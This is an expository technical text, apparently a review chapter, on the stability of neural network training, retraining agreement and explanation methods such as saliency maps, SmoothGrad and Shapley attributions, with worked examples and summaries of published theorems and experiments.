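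A large network has too many paths to list, but the sum of their absolute products can be computed in one pass. If weights only move towards zero, as when they are pruned or rounded down in absolute value, the path distance is the difference between two such sums. Gonon and colleagues computed it in 15 milliseconds for ResNet-18, an image classifier. The theorem covers skip connections, convolutions and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several values), but not attention.

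The path bound can be loose even though it is invariant. For example, a network can have ten layers of 100 units, with all weights equal to 0.1 or $-0.1$ and arranged so that every layer has spectral norm 1. Its absolute path products then add up to $10^{12}$. If every weight shrinks by 0.5% and no input exceeds 1 in absolute value, the path bound is about $5 \times 10^{10}$, while the layerwise bound with spectral norms is at most 5.1 in the same norm. Gonon and colleagues prove that their bound improves on an earlier one based on row sums, which is a different comparison.

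They also use path products to choose which weights to prune. Each weight's score is the sum of the absolute values of the products along all paths through it. On ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, removing the weights with the lowest scores gave the same accuracy as removing the smallest weights, for pruning rates between 10% and 80%. After a random rescaling of the units, pruning by path score still removed the same weights, but pruning by size removed different ones and lost much of its accuracy.

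### How accuracy can fall while the loss falls

Continued training moves the weights further than rounding does, but in a direction that lowers the loss. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the training data, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. In *Stability for the Training of Deep Neural Networks and Other Classifiers*, Berlyand, Jabin and Safsten (2020) ask when a falling loss guarantees that accuracy stays high.

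Lowering the loss need not improve accuracy. In their example, a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first class is correct. Further training changes these to 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05. The loss falls from 0.92 to 0.80, but the network now incorrectly predicts the second class.

Shmalo shows the same effect over a whole training set. He trained a network with five hidden ReLU units to separate two classes of points in the plane, with a noisy polynomial curve as the boundary. Over 25 passes through the data, the loss fell while training accuracy dropped from 48% to 38%. The example shows how accuracy can drop as the loss falls, but it does not show a drop from high accuracy, because the network started no better than guessing.

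The mechanism depends on the signed margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and so is negative for a wrong prediction. Training raised the margins of badly misclassified points without correcting them, and pushed a small cluster of barely correct points across the decision boundary. Two points in a two-class problem are enough to show this. If their signed margins change from 0.1 and $-3$ to $-0.1$ and $-2$, the average loss falls from 1.85 to 1.44, but the number of correct predictions falls from one to zero.

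### From high accuracy to small loss and back

The proof that accuracy stays high has three steps.

1. High accuracy at some time $t_0$ implies a small loss at $t_0$, if the data meet a condition described below.
2. The loss at a later time $t$ is no larger than at $t_0$. This is an assumption about training.
3. A small loss at $t$ implies high accuracy at $t$, because
$$1 - \text{accuracy} \le \frac{\text{loss}}{\log 2}.$$

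The inequality in step 3 holds because every misclassified point has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. At such a point, some other class is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct class has a probability of at most ½. Averaging the loss over all points gives the inequality. An average loss of 0.05 therefore guarantees an accuracy of at least 92.8%, but the inequality gives no guarantee when the average loss is above 0.693.

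Step 3 holds for every classifier with this loss, whatever its activation function. Anyone who can measure the loss at $t_0$ can skip step 1, and Shmalo remarks that looking at the loss is much simpler. The condition on the data mainly helps explain why an accurate network tends to have a small loss. All of these guarantees concern accuracy on the training data, which a network can keep while doing worse on new data.

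### The doubling condition

Step 1 can fail if some points are badly misclassified or if many correctly classified points have margins near zero. The theorem assumes that no points are badly misclassified, and it uses the doubling condition to control clusters of margins near zero.

A slab is the region between two parallel hyperplanes, or in the plane, a strip between two parallel lines. The condition requires that widening any slab between a smallest and a largest width by a factor $\kappa$ multiplies the share of the data inside it by at least $1 + \sigma$, until the slab contains a share $\delta$. Evenly spread data meet it with $\kappa = 2$ and $\sigma$ close to 1, because doubling a slab's width roughly doubles the number of points inside. A tight, isolated cluster violates it, because widening a slab around the cluster adds no points at first.

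The condition limits the number of small margins because a network with a piecewise linear activation function is linear on each of many regions. Within a region, the points with margins close to zero form a slab. Suppose that 80% of the points have a margin above $\eta$, that $\kappa = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.9$, and that $\delta$ exceeds 20%. Widening the range from margins within $\eta/16$ of zero to margins within $\eta$ takes four doublings, which together multiply the share of points by at least $1.9^4 \approx 13$. At most 20% of the points have margins within $\eta$ of zero, so at most about 1.5% have margins within $\eta/16$.

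The activation function matters because its kinks fold the data. Berlyand and colleagues point out that folding can break a large flat part of the data into several small ones, which can become clusters of nearly equal margins. The slabs in the theorem must therefore be cut off along the folds.

Shmalo's extension beyond the absolute value covers piecewise linear functions with finitely many critical points. This excludes ReLU, which has slope 0 at every negative number. ReLU can map widely spread points to zero, creating a cluster that was not in the data.

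Berlyand and colleagues (2020) describe their condition as explicitly verifiable on the training data. Shmalo objects that checking it would mean testing infinitely many slabs of arbitrarily small width, and that the theorem's constants are too large to be useful. His version sets a smallest width and no longer depends on a choice of slabs. But he acknowledges that checking it becomes harder as the dimension grows, and that a full check is probably impossible even in low dimensions. The number of cuts grows exponentially with the number of layers, so even one set may contain too many to check.

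The condition is also less likely to hold in high dimensions. If a data set has more pixel values per image than images, there is usually a slab that contains exactly one image, and doubling the slab's width adds no images until it is wide enough to reach a second one.

One of Shmalo's numerical examples guarantees 95% accuracy, but its assumptions are very restrictive. With its constants, the doubling condition must hold for slabs up to 3,600 units wide. Within a region between folds, a slab gains no more points once it covers the region. If the data is only a few units across, the condition, taken literally, therefore requires every region that contains data to hold more than 20% of it. At most four regions can do so, and a deep network normally has far more.

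In his experiments, Shmalo ignored the folds and tested a sample of slabs. He generated 100 two-dimensional data sets, trained a network on each, and measured the average width up to which doubling held. Among the 50 networks with the most typical accuracy, those trained on data with a larger average width had a lower loss. In later runs with leaky ReLU, test accuracy was also higher on such data. These results are correlations on artificial data, and they do not test the full condition.

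### Do retrained networks agree?

A network retrained from different random weights may be equally accurate but wrong about different inputs. Two networks with 90% accuracy can disagree on up to 20% of inputs, and the explanations of their predictions may differ too.

Weight-perturbation bounds help little here, because retrained weights can be far apart even when the functions are close. For example, swapping the two hidden units of the small network, along with their weights, leaves its function unchanged. Path products do not remove this symmetry, because the swap changes them by 12 in total. The swap also violates the sign condition.

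In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by comparing outputs. They consider ReLU networks that fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, and ask how the output changes when one training example is replaced. They prove that the whole network is stable if the early layers produce a stable signal and the next weight matrix has a rank close to 1, so that it passes on little more than a single number. They also construct a network without such a low-rank matrix whose early layers are stable but whose output is not.

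The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. If the stable signal comes from the first layer of a ten-layer network, the bound multiplies its error by a constant times $B^{19}$, where $B$ is an upper bound on the layer norms of some network that fits the data. For $B = 1.5$, $B^{19}$ is about 2,200. The theorem also assumes that training finds the smallest weights exactly, which El Harzli and colleagues describe as an idealised view of gradient-based training.

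The choice of activation function may affect agreement directly. Shamir, Lin and Coviello (2020), in *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks*, report from experiments at Google that ReLU makes retrained networks disagree more, and that smoother functions give a better tradeoff between accuracy and agreement. They propose SmeLU, which replaces ReLU's kink with a piece of a parabola:

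$$\mathrm{SmeLU}(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le -\beta \\ (x+\beta)^2/(4\beta) & -\beta < x < \beta \\ x & x \ge \beta. \end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ is half the width of the curved section. If a hidden unit has a weighted sum of $-0.01$ in one training run and $0.01$ in another, ReLU's slope is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so only the second run updates the unit's incoming weights for that example. With SmeLU and $\beta = 1$, the slopes are 0.495 and 0.505, and the updates are nearly the same.

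The theorems on changed weights do not explain this advantage. SmeLU's slopes lie between 0 and 1, as ReLU's do, so the product bound is the same for both. SmeLU also fails the condition $\phi(0) = 0$, because its value at zero is $\beta/4$. The relevant difference is curvature, which is at most $1/(2\beta)$ for SmeLU and unbounded for ReLU.

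## Checking whether a gradient explanation is stable

Curvature also determines whether a gradient attribution is stable. A bound on the output's slope limits the gradient's length but not its direction, so the gradient can still reverse between two neighbouring inputs with the same output.

### A bounded slope is not enough

Consider $f(x) = a(x) + a(-x)$, where $a$ is softplus with sharpness $\beta$. Its slope is

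$$f'(x) = \sigma(\beta x) - \sigma(-\beta x) = \tanh(\beta x/2),$$

which always lies between $-1$ and 1, so $f$ is 1-Lipschitz for every $\beta$. The slope itself changes fastest at $x = 0$, at a rate of $\beta/2$, and this is the gradient's Lipschitz constant. With ReLU instead of softplus, $f(x) = |x|$.

| Activation function | Lipschitz constant of the output | Lipschitz constant of the gradient | Gradient at $-0.1$ | Gradient at $0.1$ | Change |
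|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 20$ | 1 | 10 | −0.76 | 0.76 | 1.52 |
| ReLU | 1 | infinite | −1 | 1 | 2 |

In every row the outputs at $-0.1$ and $0.1$ are equal, so a test of output stability on these two inputs finds nothing wrong.

For a function of several inputs, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, replaces the second derivative. If its spectral norm never exceeds $K$, adding up the gradient's changes along the straight line from $u$ to $v$ shows that the gradient changes by at most $K\|u-v\|$. Conversely, if the gradient satisfies this bound for all pairs, letting $v$ approach $u$ shows that the Hessian's norm is at most $K$. A Lipschitz guarantee for the gradient therefore requires bounded curvature throughout the region it covers. The gradient of a ReLU network can be Lipschitz only in regions where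 it does not jump. For example, the gradient of $|x|$ is constant for all positive $x$.

A small slope is not necessary either. The function $1000x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 and a perfectly stable gradient.

### A theorem that appears to disagree

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, state a theorem that seems to contradict the example. Under the theorem, if a model has Lipschitz constant $L$ in a ball around an input, its saliency map (a gradient attribution with one number per pixel) has a local Lipschitz constant of order $L$, meaning at most a fixed multiple of $L$. But softplus has $L \le 1$, and the local Lipschitz constant of its gradient at $x = 0$ is $\beta/2$, which can be arbitrarily large.

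The proof explains the discrepancy. It picks the input $x^*$ in the ball for which the change in the gradient, divided by the distance from $x$, is largest. Both gradients have length at most $L$, so they differ by at most $2L$, and the ratio is at most

$$\frac{2L}{\|x - x^*\|}.$$

The theorem's "order $L$" leaves out the denominator. In the softplus example, the ratio keeps growing as the second input approaches 0, so the denominator shrinks to zero and the bound becomes infinite. The proof also uses a lemma for continuously differentiable functions, although the paper mainly considers ReLU networks.

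The gradients of an $L$-Lipschitz score at two inputs differ by at most $2L$, a bound that $|x|$ attains. This bound does not shrink as the inputs get closer.

Another theorem by Wang and colleagues does use curvature. It limits the gradient's change within a distance $\delta$ of $x$ to $\delta$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian at $x$. This is only an approximation, because curvature may be larger nearby. A guarantee has to use the largest curvature anywhere within $\delta$ of $x$. For softplus with $\beta = 20$, $x = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.3$, the approximation gives 0.03, but the gradient changes by 0.995 between 0.3 and 0.

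### Bounding curvature layer by layer

Let $J_\ell(x)$ be the matrix of slopes of the weighted sums $z^{(\ell)}$ with respect to the input, and let $D_\ell(x)$ be the diagonal matrix of activation slopes $\phi'(z^{(\ell)})$. The chain rule gives $J_\ell = W^{(\ell)} D_{\ell-1} J_{\ell-1}$. For two inputs $u$ and $v$, the difference $J_\ell(u) - J_\ell(v)$ is therefore

$$W^{(\ell)}\Big[\big(D_{\ell-1}(u) - D_{\ell-1}(v)\big)J_{\ell-1}(u) + D_{\ell-1}(v)\big(J_{\ell-1}(u) - J_{\ell-1}(v)\big)\Big].$$

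Suppose the slope of $\phi$ is at most $c$ in absolute value and is Lipschitz with constant $s$. Let $P_\ell = c^{\ell-1}\prod_{k\le\ell}\|W^{(k)}\|_2$ be the product bound for $z^{(\ell)}$.

1. The matrix $J_{\ell-1}(u)$ has norm at most $P_{\ell-1}$.
2. The weighted sums in layer $\ell-1$ change by at most $P_{\ell-1}\|u-v\|$, so the activation slopes change by at most $s\,P_{\ell-1}\|u-v\|$.
3. If $K_\ell$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of $J_\ell$, the two terms together give
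$$K_\ell = \|W^{(\ell)}\|_2\big(s\,P_{\ell-1}^2 + c\,K_{\ell-1}\big), \qquad K_1 = 0.$$

For $L$ layers, the solution is

$$K_L = \frac{s}{c}\,P_L\,(P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{L-1}).$$

Ye and Farnia (2025) derive this formula for $c = s = 1$ in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*. The activation function must have a bounded slope that changes at a bounded rate, without jumps.

| Activation function | Largest absolute slope | Lipschitz constant of the slope |
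|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.096 |
| Softplus | 1 | $\beta/4$ |
| SiLU | 1.100 | 0.5 |
| Tanh | 1 | 0.770 |
| GELU | 1.129 | 0.798 |
| ELU ($\alpha = 1$) | 1 | 1 |
| Squared ReLU | infinite | 2 |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value | 1 | infinite |
| Hardswish | 1.5 | infinite |

ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, so a program that samples second derivatives would wrongly report a curvature of 0. Replacing SiLU with Hardswish removes the guarantee, because Hardswish's slope drops from 1.5 to 1 at $x = 3$. ELU qualifies because its slope is continuous at zero, even though its second derivative jumps there. Squared ReLU fails the other condition because its slope is unbounded. Two such units in a row compute $x^4$ for positive $x$, which has unbounded curvature.

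For $a(x) + a(-x)$ the formula gives $0.71\beta$, while the true constant is $0.5\beta$. In step 2, only the largest change in any single weighted sum matters, so the length of the longest row of the first weight matrix can replace its spectral norm. Here the rows have length 1 and the spectral norm is $\sqrt2$, so the replacement makes the bound exact.

In a network of ten layers, each with spectral norm 1, the curvature bound is $9s$ for an activation function with $c = 1$. This gives 2.25 for softplus with $\beta = 1$ and 6.9 for tanh. For GELU the bound is about 32, because its slope can exceed 1 and this compounds across layers. If the spectral norms are 1.5, the softplus curvature bound rises to about 1,600, while the product bound on the slope is 58. The curvature bound grows roughly like the square of the product bound, so if the product bound is too large by some factor, the curvature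 bound is too large by roughly the square of that factor.

Standard attention has no global curvature bound. In the earlier example with values 0, $s$ and $-s$, the slope was $(1+2s^2)/3$. Both the slope and its rate of change with respect to $s$ grow without limit as $s$ increases.

### Attributions that change while the prediction holds

Real classifiers show the same effect. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) attacked the explanations of SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, on 512 ImageNet images that it classified correctly. They limited the change to each pixel value and accepted only perturbed images with the same predicted class. One attack lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the centre of the saliency map as far as possible. Each attack took 300 gradient steps. A ReLU network's gradient is constant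 between kinks, so it gives the attack no direction to step in. The researchers therefore replaced ReLU with softplus to compute the steps, and tested the resulting images on the ReLU network.

Even when each pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces changes in the units relative to a reference input. Two unrelated maps of about 50,000 pixels would share about 2% of their top 1,000. Overlap is a strict measure, since it fell this far while the overall shape of the maps stayed largely intact. The optimised attacks disrupted the maps far more. In one image of a truck, a targeted attack moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck.

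Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack, but averaging gradients along a path does not guarantee stability. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is 1-Lipschitz and equals 1 at both $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$, which are only 0.014 apart. With $(0,0)$ as the reference input, the integrated gradients are $(1, 0)$ at the first point and $(0, 1)$ at the second. The attributions add up to the change in output from the reference, so their sum is stable even though the division between the inputs changes completely.

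Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked explanations that consist of the training images with the most influence on a prediction. With perturbations of size 8, only two of the five most influential images on average remained in the top five.

They explain the fragility partly by the input's high dimension. For a model $S = g(w\cdot x)$, a perturbation that shifts each coordinate of $x$ by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes $w \cdot x$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. If $w$ has length 1 and 10,000 equal entries, this change is $100\,\varepsilon$. They call this the simplest model open to such attacks, but its gradient is always a multiple of $w$. Dividing the attributions by their sum, as they do in their experiments, therefore gives the same map at every input where the gradient is nonzero. A perturbation can change the relative importance of pixels only in a network whose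 gradient changes direction.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that both saliency maps correctly show the network's sensitivity at their respective inputs. The maps differ because the network's gradient differs between the two inputs.

### Forcing a chosen explanation

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made an image produce the saliency map of a different image. If $g$ is the network's vector of class probabilities, $h$ the explanation and $h^t$ the target map, they search for a perturbed image $x'$ that minimises

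$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2.$$

The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, keeps the output nearly constant. The experiments covered six explanation methods on VGG-16, a ReLU network for ImageNet, with 100 images per method. The perturbed images looked almost the same as the originals, but their explanations closely resembled the target explanations. No predicted class changed, and the median change in the probability vector was about 0.001. Attacks on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 gave similar results.

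Their theorem traces this to the curvature of the surface on which the output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so a strongly curved surface lets the gradient turn while the output stays the same. For a softplus network, let $n$ be the gradient divided by its length. Between two nearby points $p$ and $q$ on the surface,

$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le \beta\,C\,d(p,q),$$

where $d(p,q)$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface and $C$ depends on the weights. This path can be much longer than the straight line, so nearby images may still have very different explanations.

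The theorem also assumes that the gradient's length stays above some positive value, and the softplus example shows why. With $\beta = 1$, the gradient changes only from $-0.05$ to $0.05$, but dividing by its length turns these values into $-1$ and $1$. A saliency map scaled to a fixed total can therefore be unstable when the gradient is close to zero, even if curvature is low.

### Smoothing the activation function

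Dombrowski and colleagues propose keeping the ReLU network for predictions and computing its explanation with softplus instead. Lowering softplus's $\beta$ parameter brought the manipulated maps back towards the originals, and a value around 1 worked well. Even when the attacker targeted the smoothed explanation directly, it was much harder to manipulate. The method needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

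Replacing ReLU with softplus makes the explanation less faithful, because it now describes a different function. At $x = 0.1$, the slope of the example is 1 with ReLU but 0.05 with softplus at $\beta = 1$.

A network that uses a smooth activation function for its predictions avoids this mismatch, because its own curvature is bounded. But this bound restricts what the network can compute. If the curvature is at most $K$, the slope needs a distance of at least $2/K$ to go from $-1$ to $1$, which is 4 for $K = 0.5$ and 0.2 for $K = 10$. If the data require a sharper bend, either training raises the curvature or the network makes errors. Large weights can raise the curvature even when the activation function is smooth.

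### Averaging gradients over noise

SmoothGrad, another widely used remedy, adds normal noise $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input and averages the gradients:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+z)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[z\,f(x+z)\big].$$

The expression on the right contains no derivative, so it can vary smoothly even if $f$ has kinks. For an $L$-Lipschitz score, $f(u+z)$ and $f(v+z)$ differ by at most $L\|u-v\|$, and $z$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ in any single direction. Ye and Farnia use these two facts to prove that the averaged gradient has Lipschitz constant at most $L/\sigma$. Bounding the output's slope therefore does give a stable explanation once noise is added. Wang and colleagues prove a different bound, $2F/\sigma^2$, where $F$ is the largest absolute value of the output over all inputs. For class probabilities, $F$ is at most 1, but the scores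 of a ReLU network are usually unbounded.

For $|x|$, the averaged gradient is $2\Phi(x/\sigma) - 1$, with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The true gradient at 0.1 is 1.

| $\sigma$ | Averaged gradient at 0.1 | Change from $-0.1$ to $0.1$ | Limit from $L/\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 1.37 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

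With more noise the gradient becomes more stable, but it also moves further from the true value.

The guarantee covers the exact average, but software estimates it from a finite sample. If every gradient has length at most $L$, the average of 100 samples has a root-mean-square error of at most $L/10$. Noise also moves the image a long way in high dimensions, so the average describes a wide neighbourhood of the image. For example, an ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 per value has a typical length of 58.

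Ye and Farnia bound the loss of faithfulness by $K_L\,\sigma\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of inputs. They assume only that the activation function's slope is at most 1, but their proof also requires the slope to be Lipschitz. The result is false for ReLU. For example, for $|x|$ at $x = 0.001$ with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $c = s = 1$, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.28. The actual error is 0.99, because the averaged gradient is 0.008 instead of 1.

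Their experiments test whether separately trained networks give similar saliency maps for the same image, which is a different kind of stability. They compared the 500 most important pixels in each map on 512 ImageNet test images, using 100 noisy copies of each image and noise with a standard deviation of 15% of the pixel range. The table shows the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It covers ResNets and two newer designs that use GELU, the transformer Swin-T and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T.

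| Networks compared | Plain gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s trained on different images | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T | 0.035 | 0.079 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.047 | 0.100 |

Averaging increased the agreement by a factor of about two or more, but even in the best result, two networks shared only about a fifth of their most important pixels. On a second measure, which compares the maps' visual structure, averaging left the agreement between Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T unchanged at 0.201 for the plain gradient and lowered it from 0.268 to 0.242 for integrated gradients.

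Ye and Farnia also report that the distance between the maps of two networks falls steadily as $\sigma$ grows. Part of that fall may be uninformative, because averaging shrinks the gradients, and two maps close to zero are close to each other. The pixel rankings do not have this problem. Ye and Farnia suggest less smoothing to find the cause of a particular mistake, where faithfulness matters most, and more to discover general patterns in the data.

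Wang and colleagues perturbed the inputs to ResNet-50 in attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. They measured how much the map's direction changed, aggregated over four perturbation sizes. The result was 0.93 for the plain gradient, 0.76 for integrated gradients and 0.49 for the gradient averaged over normally distributed noise. Averaging helped much less on CIFAR-10, where the plain gradient scored 0.70 and the averaged gradient 0.62.

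### Training for low curvature

Training can also penalise curvature directly. For this purpose, Wang and colleagues add the largest eigenvalue of

$$J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

to the training loss, where $J$ is the matrix of slopes of the scores and $p$ the vector of class probabilities. This is the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss within one linear region of a ReLU network.

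On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the penalty lowered the same measure of change for the plain gradient from 0.70 to 0.45. The network reached 81.2% accuracy, and each pass through the training data took 0.18 hours, compared with 0.24 for training on attacked images. A competing method that penalises changes in integrated gradients gave the most stable attributions, but it took longer to train and was less accurate.

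The penalty does not guarantee a stable gradient, because it ignores the kinks. The middle matrix is the slope matrix of softmax, whose norm is at most ½, so the eigenvalue is at most half the square of the norm of $J$. Training can reduce the eigenvalue by making the scores less steep or the probabilities more extreme. For example, if a network's two scores are $|x|$ and 0, the eigenvalue is the same at $-0.1$ and $0.1$ and never exceeds ¼, but the gradient of the first score changes from $-1$ to $1$ between those points.

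### Regions where the gradient is constant

A ReLU network's gradient does not change at all until some unit switches on or off. If $z_i$ is the weighted sum of unit $i$, the distance to the nearest switch is

$$\min_i \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\|\nabla z_i(x)\|},$$

where the minimum runs over all hidden units with a nonzero gradient. Within this distance the saliency map is exactly constant.

In the small network at $(2,1)$, the weighted sums are 3 and 1 and their gradients both have length 1.41, so the nearest points where the two units switch are 2.12 and 0.71 away. The first score depends only on the first unit, so its gradient stays at $(2,2)$ up to a distance of 2.12. The gradient of the second score can change at 0.71. An explanation of why the first class beats the second uses the gradients of both scores, so it can also change at 0.71, even though the earlier margin certificate guarantees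 the predicted class up to 1.25.

The guarantee requires no smoothing, so it does not make the explanation less faithful. In a large network, however, some unit is usually close to switching, and Wang and colleagues note that the gradient's direction is usually consistent only in an extremely small neighbourhood. They point to MMR, a training method that pushes the boundaries of the linear regions away from the training points, but add that provable defences of this kind did not yet scale to large models. Networks with GELU or SiLU generally have no linear regions, so a guarantee for them has to use the curvature bound.

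### Saliency maps of 1-Lipschitz networks

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant to 1 appears to improve its saliency maps in practice. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, 2022) reports that when such networks are trained with a loss from optimal transport theory, their saliency maps are concentrated on the essential parts of the image and contain little noise. The paper also reports that these maps outperform other explanation methods across several models and metrics, and align unusually well with human explanations on ImageNet.

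He also proves that the gradient in these networks encodes the direction towards the nearest adversarial example. For example, the function $|x| - 1$ has a score of 2 and a slope of 1 at $x = 3$, so moving a distance of 2 against the gradient leads exactly to the boundary at $x = 1$. The gradient can then be interpreted as the smallest change that would alter the decision.

A gradient map can be unstable even if it has little noise and a clear meaning. For $|x| - 1$, the nearest boundary is at 1 for positive inputs and at $-1$ for negative ones, so the gradient reverses at 0 even though it gives the right direction on both sides. In a network with one input, activation functions that preserve the gradient's length keep the slope at 1 or $-1$, so it can change only by jumping between the two. With more inputs, the gradient can in principle turn gradually, but in GroupSort networks it still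 changes in jumps because they are piecewise linear.

The Lipschitz constant alone therefore does not account for the more stable explanations that *Sparks of Explainability* measured for 1-Lipschitz networks. It limits any change in the gradient to a length of 2, whereas the gradient of an unconstrained network with slopes of 1,000 could change by 2,000. This advantage disappears if the maps are scaled to the same total before they are compared. Averaging the gradient of a 1-Lipschitz network over noisy copies of the input does guarantee stability, because the averaged gradient has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$. This averaging also makes the explanation less faithful, by as much as in any other network.

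## Checking explanations built from queries, internal features or circuits

A gradient attribution can change abruptly because the gradient itself can change abruptly. Attributions computed from the network's outputs on altered inputs avoid this problem, and limiting the output's slope is enough to make most of them stable. Explanations based on internal features or circuits need a different guarantee, because two inputs with the same output can produce very different hidden-layer values.

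### Attributions from altered inputs

Removal-based methods such as SHAP have to fill in values for the features they remove. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves stability theorems for three ways of doing so.

- Baseline: each hidden feature takes a fixed value, such as zero.
- Marginal: the method averages over values from the whole data set, whatever the visible features are.
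- Conditional: the method averages over values that the data make likely given the visible features.

Let $f(x_S)$ be the resulting output when only the features in the set $S$ are visible. Leave-one-out is the drop in the output when only feature $i$ is hidden. The average over subsets that SHAP estimates is the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \frac1d\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big),$$

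where $d$ is the number of features. Suppose the model has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the method uses baseline or marginal values. The proof then takes three steps.

1. Two inputs $x$ and $x'$ receive the same filled-in values, so the altered inputs differ only in the visible features. For every $S$, the output therefore changes by at most $L\|x-x'\|$.
2. In both formulas, the positive weights add up to 1 and the negative ones to $-1$. Each attribution therefore changes by at most $2L\|x-x'\|$.
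3. With $d$ attributions, the whole vector changes by at most $2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x-x'\|$.

RISE averages the outputs over subsets containing feature $i$ with only positive weights, so its factor is $\sqrt d$ instead of $2\sqrt d$. The activation function enters the theorem only through $L$, so the theorem covers ReLU even though the curvature bound on gradients is infinite for ReLU.

The factor $2\sqrt d$ is about 111 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and 16 if the method treats the image as 64 patches. For leave-one-out, the factor cannot be much smaller because some functions reach $\sqrt d + \sqrt{d-1}$.

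### A function of two features

The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but with a baseline of zero, its integrated gradients shift all the attribution from the first feature to the second between $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$. Shapley values at $(1, 0.99)$ can be computed with the same baseline by setting hidden features to zero. The function then outputs 0 with both features hidden, 1 with only the first visible, 0.99 with only the second visible, and 1 with both visible. Revealing the first feature adds 1 if the second is still hidden and 0.01 if it is already visible, so the first feature's Shapley value is the average, 0.505.

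| Method | At $(1, 0.99)$ | At $(0.99, 1)$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Shapley value | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.014 |
| Leave-one-out | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 0.014 |

The inputs are also 0.014 apart, and the theorem allows a change of up to 0.04. Leave-one-out is stable here but not very informative. Removing either feature alone hardly lowers the maximum, so both attributions are close to zero even though the two features together account for the whole output.

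Lin and colleagues tested the dependence on $L$ by training networks on wine-quality data and MNIST with increasing weight decay, which keeps weights small and so lowers the product bound. With more weight decay, Shapley values changed less when the inputs changed, for every tested method of filling in removed features. Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as often far too conservative because the bounds use a global Lipschitz constant.

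### Filling the gaps from the data

With conditional values, the first step of the proof fails, because changing a visible feature also changes the values filled in for the hidden ones. Lin and colleagues therefore also assume that the output never exceeds $B$ in absolute value and that the conditional distribution changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. They measure this change by total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions. The constant $L$ in the theorem then becomes $L + 2BM$.

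For two standardised, normally distributed features, the formula gives $M = 0.58$ when their correlation is 0.5 and $M = 5.0$ when it is 0.99. For a class probability, where $B = 1$, a correlation of 0.99 adds about 10 to the Lipschitz constant.

For some data, no finite $M$ exists. Suppose $x_1$ is positive in half the data, and $x_2$ is either 0 or 1, with probability 0.9 of being 1 when $x_1$ is positive and 0.1 otherwise. The model $f(x) = x_2$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and does not depend on $x_1$. At $x_2 = 1$, its conditional Shapley values are $(-0.2, 0.7)$ just below $x_1 = 0$ and $(0.2, 0.3)$ just above. An arbitrarily small change in $x_1$ can therefore reverse the sign of its attribution.

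### When the model changes instead

Lin and colleagues' second theorem compares two models at the same input. For Shapley values and leave-one-out, the attributions differ by at most $2\sqrt d$ times the largest difference between the models' outputs. If rounding the weights changes a score by at most 0.01 on every altered version of a CIFAR-10 image, the image's vector of Shapley values moves a distance of at most 1.1. With a zero baseline, no altered image is longer than the original, so the earlier bounds on rounding error, which grow with the length of the input, can provide the limit on the score change.

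With baseline or marginal values, the models must also be close on inputs that never occur in the data. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, the models $f(x) = x_1$ and $g(x) = x_2$ give identical predictions on all of it. But at $(1,1)$, with a zero baseline, their attributions are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

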